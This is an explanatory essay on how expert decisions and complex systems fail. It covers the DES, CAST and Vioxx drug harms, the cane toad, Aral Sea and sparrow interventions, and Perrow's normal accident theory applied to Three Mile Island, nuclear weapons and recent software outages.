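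In 1953 William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago published *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, a trial in which 840 pregnant women took DES and 806 took identical placebo tablets. They reported that the drug did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or deaths of babies. The Smiths replied that they had never recommended it for every pregnancy. This was a fair point, since the Chicago women were mostly healthy and the Smiths' patients were at high risk. George Smith also said he wished the Smiths had used a placebo in their own research.

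Prescriptions fell, but doctors went on giving DES to pregnant women for another 18 years. The 1962 law did not stop them. Expert panels reviewing older drugs for the government under its new standard rated DES "possibly effective" in pregnancy. By then, Dieckmann's trial data already contained evidence of harm. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), a reanalysis of those data, found that women on DES had had more miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns.

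In the late 1960s doctors in Boston saw eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare even in older women. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues compared each patient with four healthy women of the same age. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 healthy women's mothers had. The FDA told doctors in 1971 to stop prescribing DES in pregnancy, but some European doctors continued prescribing it until 1978.

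The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans, counting mothers and children, were exposed. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer. Other harms were much more common:

| By age 45 | Daughters exposed to DES | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33% | 15% |
| Premature delivery | 53% | 18% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 15% | 3% |

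The 1953 trial had about 420 daughters in its DES group. If researchers had followed them all into adulthood, they would have had about a one in three chance of seeing even one case of the cancer, but they would almost certainly have noticed the daughters' higher rates of infertility and premature delivery.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and killed the patient

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The FDA approved both drugs in the 1980s, and many doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. The extra beats were a surrogate measure, one that is quick to record and stands in for the outcome that matters to patients.

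The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), or CAST, tested the assumption. Its doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. The treatment therefore appeared to work for everyone in the comparison. The researchers stopped the two drugs in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial.

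| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the researchers stopped it for the same reason. In 1991 nobody knew how the drugs killed. They probably did so by slowing electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm when part of the muscle is short of blood.

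Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients and had seen no sign of this danger. When a patient with a damaged heart dies suddenly, the disease appears to be the cause, and only a comparison with similar patients off the drug can show that too many are dying. The lack of such a comparison mattered more than the number of patients, since CAST found the danger with half as many. The journalist Thomas Moore later estimated that drugs of this kind had killed some 50,000 Americans. His figure depends on how many people took them and how ill they were, neither of which anyone knows precisely, but the trial leaves little doubt that the true number was large.

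### Vioxx and the benefit of the doubt

In 1999 Merck began selling rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx. It paid for VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Patients on Vioxx had half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but 20 of them had heart attacks, against 4 on naproxen.

The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, so the difference in heart attacks could mean either that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Merck's scientists attributed the difference to naproxen. To explain all of it, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The 2000 paper also reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. In 2005 the journal's editors objected that Merck had known of the other three before publication, and Merck replied that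 they had happened after the trial's cut-off date.

The FDA added the VIGOR results to Vioxx's label in 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug. In September 2004, a trial in people who had had bowel polyps found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among those on a placebo, in groups of about 1,300 each. Merck withdrew the drug within days.

In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, FDA safety officer David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increase in risk seen in trials to the number of Americans taking the drug. Merck rejected the figure, and critics pointed out that many users took Vioxx for shorter periods than the trial patients or had healthier hearts. Graham's earlier estimate, based on a comparison with a rival painkiller, was about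 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths. The placebo trial established that Vioxx was dangerous, but not which of these totals is closer to the true number.

### What a trial before approval cannot detect

Since 1962 companies have tested new drugs much more thoroughly, and regulators and manufacturers later withdraw only a few percent of them for safety reasons. Yet most trials before approval are too small to find rare harms. Suppose that a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 10,000 and a company gives it to 3,000 people. The chance that none of them is injured is

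(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.74

so the chance of seeing even one case is about 26 percent. If half of the 3,000 take a placebo, it falls to 14 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a single case, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people. If a million patients then take it, about 100 will be injured.

A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk higher than about 1 in 1,000. Even one case would often not be enough to reveal the harm, because a doctor might put it down to chance.

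Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, the very old and people with several illnesses, and most of them end within months or a few years. Regulators therefore rely on doctors to report suspected side effects once a drug is on sale. Doctors are good at noticing strange injuries, such as missing limbs or a cancer that young women almost never get, but much worse at noticing a rise in something common. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, caused heart attacks, and a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

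## Why did specialists' interventions in nature backfire?

Merck withdrew Vioxx within days of the trial that confirmed its danger, but nobody has been able to remove the cane toads that entomologists working for Queensland's sugar industry released in 1935 to protect the crop from beetles. The entomologists expected no harm. Soviet irrigation planners, who dried up most of the Aral Sea, expected it to shrink and thought the benefits justified it. Mao Zedong went against biologists' advice when his government killed almost all of China's sparrows.

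### The case for the cane toad

Sugar cane grubs, the larvae of scarab beetles, eat the roots of the cane. Entomologists in Puerto Rico brought in cane toads, a large and poisonous American species, in 1920 and 1924. In 1931 Raquel Dexter examined the stomachs of 300 toads from 18 places in the island's cane districts. Scarab beetles made up 43 percent of the food by bulk, and the species whose grubs damage cane made up just over a quarter. She presented the results to an international congress of sugar technologists in 1932. In 1934 the entomologist George Wolcott wrote in *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* that the grubs had gone from a major pest to a comparative rarity, and that the toad was "almost entirely responsible".

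Stomach contents show what toads eat, but not whether they eat enough beetles to protect a crop. Wolcott himself mentioned that farmers had switched to other varieties of cane. Half a century later, W. J. Freeland argued that unusually wet and dry seasons had reduced the beetles, according to *Of Toads and May beetles*, an online project on the question. But Wolcott also saw five times as many of one wasp on the cliffs of San Juan, where traffic and a lack of pools kept toads scarce, as anywhere on the south coast. The wasp lives on a harmless scarab beetle, so this rough comparison suggests that toads can suppress some beetles and that the Puerto Rican success may have been partly real.

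That evidence was still weak for Queensland, which had different beetles. Toads hunt on the ground, but Queensland's adult cane beetles fly up into trees to feed, and their grubs stay in the soil. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* notes that Queensland's scientists already had the relevant observations of the beetles but ignored them. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations never established whether the toads would eat the beetles, and nobody studied how the toads were likely to affect the environment.

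The tests would have been easy to run. The bureau's entomologist, Reginald Mungomery, kept the toads in an enclosure near Cairns to breed, and he could have put cane beetles in with them. He also knew the toads were poisonous, but nobody seems to have asked what would happen to an Australian lizard that ate one. The Queensland Historical Atlas describes how he and two colleagues took care to avoid the poison glands when they collected 102 toads from lawns in Hawaii.

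### Froggatt's warning

Few Australian experts saw a problem with introducing the cane toad, and the country's main science agency, Queensland's premier and the prime minister all supported it. In 1926, Australian experts had released an Argentinian moth, *Cactoblastis*, which destroyed the prickly pear cactus that was overrunning farmland. But the moth's caterpillars eat cacti, and Australia has no native cacti, whereas a toad eats almost any animal it can swallow.

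Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, publicly objected that the toad had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year round. He warned that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus", as quoted in the National Museum of Australia's *Cane toads introduced*. Other scientists called him pessimistic and incurably biased. The federal government halted further releases, then allowed them again in 1936. Queensland's entomologists bred about 62,000 young toads from the Hawaiian stock, according to the zoologist Roger Downie (2023).

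The entomologists were competent by the standards of the 1930s, when releasing foreign animals without studying their wider effects was normal practice. This excuses their ignorance about native wildlife more than their ignorance about the beetles, because the whole plan depended on toads being able to catch the beetles.

### What the toads did

The toads did not control the beetles, and farmers now use insecticides. The toads spread across more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Their poisons, called bufadienolides, stop the heart. *Choosy cannibals*, a study of toad tadpoles, notes that no native Australian animal makes these poisons. Australian predators that eat frogs therefore had no reason to avoid toads and little resistance to the poison.

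The effects of cane toads vary greatly between species. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two kinds of giant monitor lizard at 45 sites. The yellow-spotted monitor collapsed when toads arrived, and at most sites it had not recovered, even where toads had been present for up to 80 years. In other surveys, its numbers fell by more than 90 percent. The lace monitor, which lives in the east, was largely unaffected. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles fell sharply and others did not. *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, found that none of the native frogs it tracked had become less common by the end.

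Scientists did not publish a survey of the cane toads' effects on native animals until 1975, and without counts from before the release, they could not easily separate the damage from natural changes. The harm to people was small, so the introduction was a catastrophe only if the loss of predators across a large part of a continent counts as lasting damage to a region. It is a clearer example of how a consensus of specialists can rest on a few untested assumptions.

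### How the Aral Sea shrank

The Aral Sea lies in the deserts of Central Asia and has no outlet. In 1960 it was the world's fourth largest lake. Two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, feed it, and water leaves almost entirely by evaporation. The change in its volume in a year is

ΔV = Q + P − E

where Q is the water from the rivers, P the rain and snow that fall on the sea, and E the evaporation. Groundwater adds a little more. The geographer Philip Micklin, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), gives these annual averages, in cubic kilometres:

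| Period | River inflow | Rain and snow | Evaporation | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–1960 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 64.1 | −0.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 42.8 | 8.4 | 63.3 | −12.2 |
| 1970–1985 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 56.2 | −33.3 |

In the last period the sea covered about 53,700 square kilometres on average, so a yearly loss of 33.3 cubic kilometres lowered its level by about 62 centimetres. A shrinking lake loses less water to evaporation because its surface is smaller, so it eventually settles at a new size. With so little river water arriving, that size would be a small fraction of the original.

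Soviet ministries took the water mainly to grow cotton, so that the country could supply itself and export the rest. Farmers had already expanded the irrigated area from about 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960. The sea hardly changed during that time, because smaller floods left less water to evaporate from the marshes and lakes of the river deltas. By the 1960s, little more water could be saved this way. By 1980, people were using 85 cubic kilometres a year that never returned to the rivers, 94 percent of it for irrigation. Dry years in the 1970s made the shortage worse.

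### What the Soviet planners foresaw

According to Micklin, planners predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that expanding irrigation would shrink the Aral Sea, even though the previous sixty years of irrigation had been harmless. Some experts thought it both desirable and inevitable that the sea would shrink to a salty remnant, since a cubic metre of water earned far more on a field than in the sea. Multinational Monitor (1990) reports that the planners did not consider the effect on the sea, although several scientists warned them. Micklin's account is more convincing because he cites Soviet publications from the time that discuss the loss openly.

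The planners wrongly believed that the sea had little influence on the climate beyond its shores, that the first salts left on the dry bed would be fairly harmless to plants, and that the more toxic ones would form a hard crust that the wind could not lift. Some hoped to farm the bed. A few scientists predicted serious damage, but the planners did not listen.

No such crust formed. Satellites began to detect large storms of salt and dust in 1975, with plumes up to 500 kilometres long. By the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land, including the irrigated Amu Darya delta. Summers near the sea became hotter and winters colder. In the northern delta the growing season shortened by about ten days, and cotton farms there had to switch to rice.

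Between 1960 and 1987, the Aral Sea lost two-thirds of its volume and became nearly three times as salty. Twenty of its 24 native fish species disappeared, and the commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to nothing by the early 1980s.

The health effects are harder to measure. 17 Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* reports that the dust contained pesticide and fertiliser residues, and that infant mortality in Karakalpakstan, the region south of the sea, reached 60 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s, the highest in the Soviet Union. But Micklin's Soviet sources attributed the region's intestinal disease and throat cancer mainly to dirty drinking water. The same people drank the water and breathed the dust, so we can't tell from these figures how much illness came from the exposed seabed.

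Soviet planners chose to sacrifice the Aral Sea, but they failed to predict the salt storms that followed. It is unclear whether better forecasts would have changed their decision. Nearly 40 million people lived in the region by the 1980s, and irrigated land produced more than 90 percent of its harvest. Estimates of the yearly damage ranged from 93 million roubles for the lower Amu Darya to as much as 2 billion for the whole area, though Micklin considered none of the figures accurate. The planners had compared the value of crops with the direct income from the sea, which left out the people who lived downwind. They could have kept more of the sea without giving up cotton, because in the early 1980s about 40 percent of the water they diverted never reached a crop.

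Kazakhstan has partly restored the small northern section of the Aral Sea. In 2005 engineers finished the Kok-Aral Dam, which keeps the Syr Darya's water from draining south. The water level there rose, the water became less salty, and fishermen returned. Most of the much larger southern section has dried out.

### China's war on sparrows

Mao put sparrows on a list of four national pests in the mid-1950s after farmers complained that they ate grain. Sparrows eat grain, especially in winter, but insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of their chicks' diet. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, and that Prussia then had insect outbreaks and had to import the birds again. He asked for more research before any decision. In 1958 the government mobilised millions of people to destroy nests and to bang pots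 until exhausted birds fell from the sky. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

Historians have long suspected that the campaign worsened the famine of 1959–1961, in which between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, tested the idea. Nobody had counted sparrows at the time, so they used modern bird sightings and data on climate and terrain to score how well each county suits the birds. They took harvests from 610 rural counties out of local histories that committees compiled decades later, when officials had less reason to exaggerate. They then estimated

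Y<sub>ct</sub> = Σ<sub>τ</sub> β<sub>τ</sub> · S<sub>c</sub> · 1[t = τ] + φ<sub>c</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>ct</sub>

Here Y<sub>ct</sub> is the harvest or death rate of county c in year t, and S<sub>c</sub> is its sparrow score. The term 1[t = τ] equals 1 in year τ and 0 in other years. φ<sub>c</sub> accounts for lasting differences between counties, λ<sub>t</sub> accounts for whatever affected all counties in a given year, and ε<sub>ct</sub> is the unexplained remainder. In this difference-in-differences design, each β<sub>τ</sub> shows how much the gap between good and poor sparrow country in year τ differed from the gap in 1957.

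Before the campaign, counties well suited to sparrows had not been doing worse than others in harvests or death rates. Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation higher in sparrow suitability lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground, did not suffer in the same way. The government, expecting better harvests without sparrows, took more grain from the counties where harvests had fallen most. In 1960 such a county had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 33.9. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the lost harvest and almost two million deaths to the killing of the sparrows.

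The harvest estimate is more secure than the death toll. The method could mislead if officials in good sparrow country also enforced other damaging policies more zealously, but the harvest results held up when Frank and colleagues controlled for several of those policies. The deaths were concentrated in 1960. Over the whole of 1958–1961, the link between score and deaths is statistically unclear, although counties in the top half of scores had significantly more deaths than those in the bottom half. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people if the government had not taken so much grain.

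This disaster is weak evidence that experts make catastrophic mistakes, because the biologists were right. In late 1959 the academy sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

### Why the damage is hard to undo

Introduced animals can keep multiplying after people stop releasing them, whereas the amount of CFCs in the air slowly falls once factories stop making them. A female cane toad can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time, and toads have spread by as much as 55 kilometres a year. If each generation were twice as large as the last, the 2,400 toads released in August 1935 would become more than two billion after 20 generations. Limits on food and space stop such growth, but attempts at control fail because the survivors can multiply again. A population that can double each generation can recover from the loss of 99 percent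 of its members in fewer than seven generations (log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6).

*Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Crossland, Haramura and colleagues, 2012) describes traps baited with the toads' own poison, which attracts toad tadpoles and repels most native species. The traps removed almost every toad tadpole from the ponds where the researchers set them. But to clear Australia of toads, people would have to trap pond after pond before toads from neighbouring ponds moved back in.

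Effects also pass through food webs, from one species to others that eat it, compete with it or serve as its food. The Puerto Rican toads ate both harmless scarab beetles and the wasps that preyed on the beetles' grubs, so both insects became rare where toads were common. Dexter's figures showed toads eating both before any were shipped to Queensland. Zhu Xi could predict trouble in China because he knew what sparrows ate. Queensland's entomologists had looked at the toads' diet in Puerto Rico, but the worst damage in Australia came from predators eating the toads.

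Experimenters can't always test an intervention safely first. Doctors can stop giving a drug, as they did in the heart-rhythm trial, but testing a breeding animal outdoors means releasing it. Cage experiments can show whether a toad catches a beetle and whether a lizard survives eating a toad, but not how far toads will spread. Chinese officials could have tested their plan more safely by killing the sparrows in a few counties, comparing the harvests, and letting birds from neighbouring counties return.

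Soviet planners could not test the effects of irrigation on the Aral Sea in advance, but the changes were slow enough for them to observe. The sea had fallen by more than two metres by 1971, and satellites had detected the salt storms by 1975. The planners still expanded the irrigated area from about 6.5 million hectares in 1980 to 7.6 million in 1987. By then, saving the sea would have required taking water from farms that most of the region's people depended on.

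## Are accidents inevitable in some systems?

The Aral Sea shrank slowly enough for Soviet planners to watch it happen, but the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose core partly melted in 1979, made their worst mistake within five minutes of the start of the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow advised the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. If he is right, greater competence can make accidents in these systems rarer but cannot eliminate them.

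### Complexity and coupling

Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so engineers add backups and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way nobody planned for, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, explains that the danger depends on two properties of the system.

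Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect or cannot see. It is high when parts share a supply, feed back on one another, or can be observed only indirectly. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a problem in one stage can spread unexpectedly to the other. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle affects the far end in predictable ways, and Perrow calls such systems linear. Possible interactions also increase faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 parts has 19,900.

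Tight coupling is a lack of slack, which let trouble spread from bank to bank in 2008. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because the cause of a break is easy to understand but the water can't be stopped. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

A normal accident arises from the unforeseen interaction of several small failures in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. "Normal" here means that the possibility is built into the system, and such accidents may still be very rare. Perrow placed systems on a chart by his own judgement:

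| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, genetic engineering |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, welfare agencies |

Systems that are both tightly coupled and complex also create a dilemma about who should be in charge. When events move fast and in a fixed sequence, someone at the top who can see the whole system needs to give the orders. But when small failures combine in unexpected ways, only the operators close to them can work out what is going on. Perrow thought it was perhaps impossible for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that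 could kill hundreds of people in a single accident.

### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

In the Three Mile Island reactor, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate loop of water boiled and drove the turbine. Four things went wrong at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979:

1. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, probably because workers clearing a blocked filter had let water into the air lines that controlled the valves. The reactor shut down within seconds, but the fuel went on giving off heat.
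2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. No water got through for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have alerted the operators.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.
4. A recently installed light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

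Emergency cooling water began to flow into the reactor automatically after two minutes. Steam bubbles were forming in the loop and pushing water up into the tank whose level the operators used to judge how full the system was, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill up, so they cut the emergency flow. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had a second valve behind it closed. By then, about half the core had melted or was about to.

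Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before and that the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. He considers the combination a normal accident. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, disagrees and blames management, especially for failing to pass on information. An event at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, is good evidence for his view. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, describes the reactor there as nearly identical to Three Mile Island's and from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox.

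On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse too, after a loss of feedwater. For about 20 minutes the crew responded almost exactly as the Three Mile Island crew later would, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Then an operator, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The accident there may have baffled the operators, as Perrow says, but the manufacturer had the information to prevent it.

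### How safety devices add risk

Backups and alarms can also fail and interact with other parts in a system. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted because a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. The 1986 test that led to the Chernobyl disaster was also meant to improve safety.

Backups also protect less than they would if they failed independently. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both pumps, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. In the 1980s an airliner leaving Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

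People may also take more risks when they trust a backup. Both rubber seals in one of Challenger's rocket booster joints failed when NASA launched the shuttle in cold weather. Dulac, Marais and Leveson write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that managers went ahead with the launch partly because each joint had a second seal.

Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism of backups but think Perrow's conclusion from it is too pessimistic. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design, or separate parts so that a failure cannot spread. They can protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as lifeboats do whatever sinks the ship. Perrow also recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people will accept their cost, since complex and tightly coupled designs are often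 cheaper to run.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley, later joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, which they called high reliability organisations. They spent time in air traffic control centres and on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons.

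Researchers studying aircraft carriers saw something like an answer to Perrow's dilemma. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. At least three people check the setting of the gear that stops each aircraft. Anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until somebody fixes it or takes it over. Crews train constantly and learn from simulations and stories as well as accidents. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini concluded that authority followed rank in quiet periods and skill in busy ones.

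Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. The seaman's freedom is also narrow, because he can stop a landing but cannot order one. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

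Roberts's test for a high reliability organisation is also too easy to pass. She asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not, and set the threshold at tens of thousands. If a disaster is possible at every second, an organisation that has one every day passes, because it avoids disaster more than 86,000 times a day. The carrier studies are good evidence that training and shared responsibility help people manage a hazard they understand, but much weaker evidence that they help with a hazard nobody understands yet.

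### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a favourable case for the high reliability school, since the military had discipline, money, many backups and every reason to avoid an accident. Sagan used formerly secret archives to assemble a history of close calls.

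During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew was monitoring the early warning radar there, so that commanders who lost contact with the radar could tell a technical fault from an attack. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a Soviet attack.

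A false alarm in 1979 also fits Perrow's description. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, attributes it to data from a training tape entering the warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. For some minutes the United States prepared to retaliate against what appeared to be a major Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also gave more weight to self-interest, finding that services and units often protected themselves instead of learning from accidents. Defenders of high reliability can reply that no accident led to war, and that in 1979 officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Sagan credits this more to individual common sense than to the system.

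The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence for either side. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, there would be a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. The close calls are better evidence because they show that several layers of protection failed, though they don't show how close the last layer came to failing.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the 2011 paper, objects that both schools treat accidents as chains of failures. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because unfolding its legs produced a brief signal that the software registered as touchdown, which led the software to shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A backup computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too.

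Human decisions can combine in the same way. A ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people, after those responsible for its design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions without seeing how they would affect the others. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability, meaning that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which depends on how the parts work together. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made matters worse. Leveson recommends first identifying the outcomes to prevent, then asking which limits on the whole system, including its managers and regulators, would prevent them.

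This usefully corrects Perrow's emphasis on failures but supports his deeper point that testing each part separately cannot establish that a system is safe. It also makes the problem look more manageable, since a designer who had asked what else could produce a touchdown signal might have saved the lander.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are badly defined. Even Perrow applies them inconsistently, since his chart puts mining among the complex systems but his text gives it as an example of a linear one. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, add that no safety record, however long, can rule out a future normal accident. An analyst can also make an accident count as normal, or not, by choosing where the system starts and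 ends.

A weaker version of the claim, that more complex and more tightly coupled plants have more accidents, can be tested. Frederick Wolf tested it on American oil refineries, using an index of complexity based on the number of processing units in each refinery and the pipes and control points linking them. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous substances. But a refinery with more units and pipes also has more parts that can leak, so ordinary component failures could produce the same pattern.

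In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. He suggests that managers can make a plant tightly coupled by cutting its budget. If so, coupling is partly a choice, and some accidents that look inevitable result from budget cuts.

Sammarco tested the claim about complexity in the laboratory by having 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. The participants found the complex versions harder to predict, observe and use. This supports Perrow's account of why operators get confused, but the study did not measure accidents.

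### Two software failures

When the date changed to 2000, many computer systems failed, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow found this reassuring and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Since then, far more organisations have come to depend on the same few suppliers.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that runs in the most privileged part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a routine update to its detection rules, and about 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. In its root cause analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike reported that one type of rule had 21 fields but the software supplied only 20 values.

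CrowdStrike's earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st and last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value and the tests did not reveal the problem. The new update needed that value. CrowdStrike's checking program was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be there, and the software on customers' machines did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list. The company had also not tried the update on a small group of customers first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

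This was hardly a normal accident, even though distribution of the update was very tightly coupled. Either of two standard precautions, checking the length of a list or releasing the update in stages, would have prevented most of the harm.

The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 fits Perrow's definition better. Amazon Web Services rents computing power to much of the internet. According to Amazon's summary, three independent copies of a program, run for resilience, kept the internet address records of a widely used database up to date. One copy became unusually slow. While it was still working through an old list of addresses, another copy installed a newer list and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the other copy promptly deleted as outdated.

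The database had no address, and none of the three copies could repair the record. Engineers restored it by hand in under three hours. By then another system had lost contact with the physical servers it managed. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and its requests piled up and expired before it could finish them. Full recovery took about 14 hours. No equipment had broken, and the accident could not have happened in this form with a single copy. A sceptic could still call it a preventable programming error, since engineers have known for decades that programs acting on the same record can interfere with each other.

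### Which disasters fit Perrow's definition?

Perrow judged that some of the most famous accidents were not true system accidents. These were Chernobyl, Challenger, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which he says killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. In each, designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Chernobyl is a borderline case, because xenon, steam and the control rods interacted within seconds in a way the operators could not see. But the designers had already measured the most dangerous effects.

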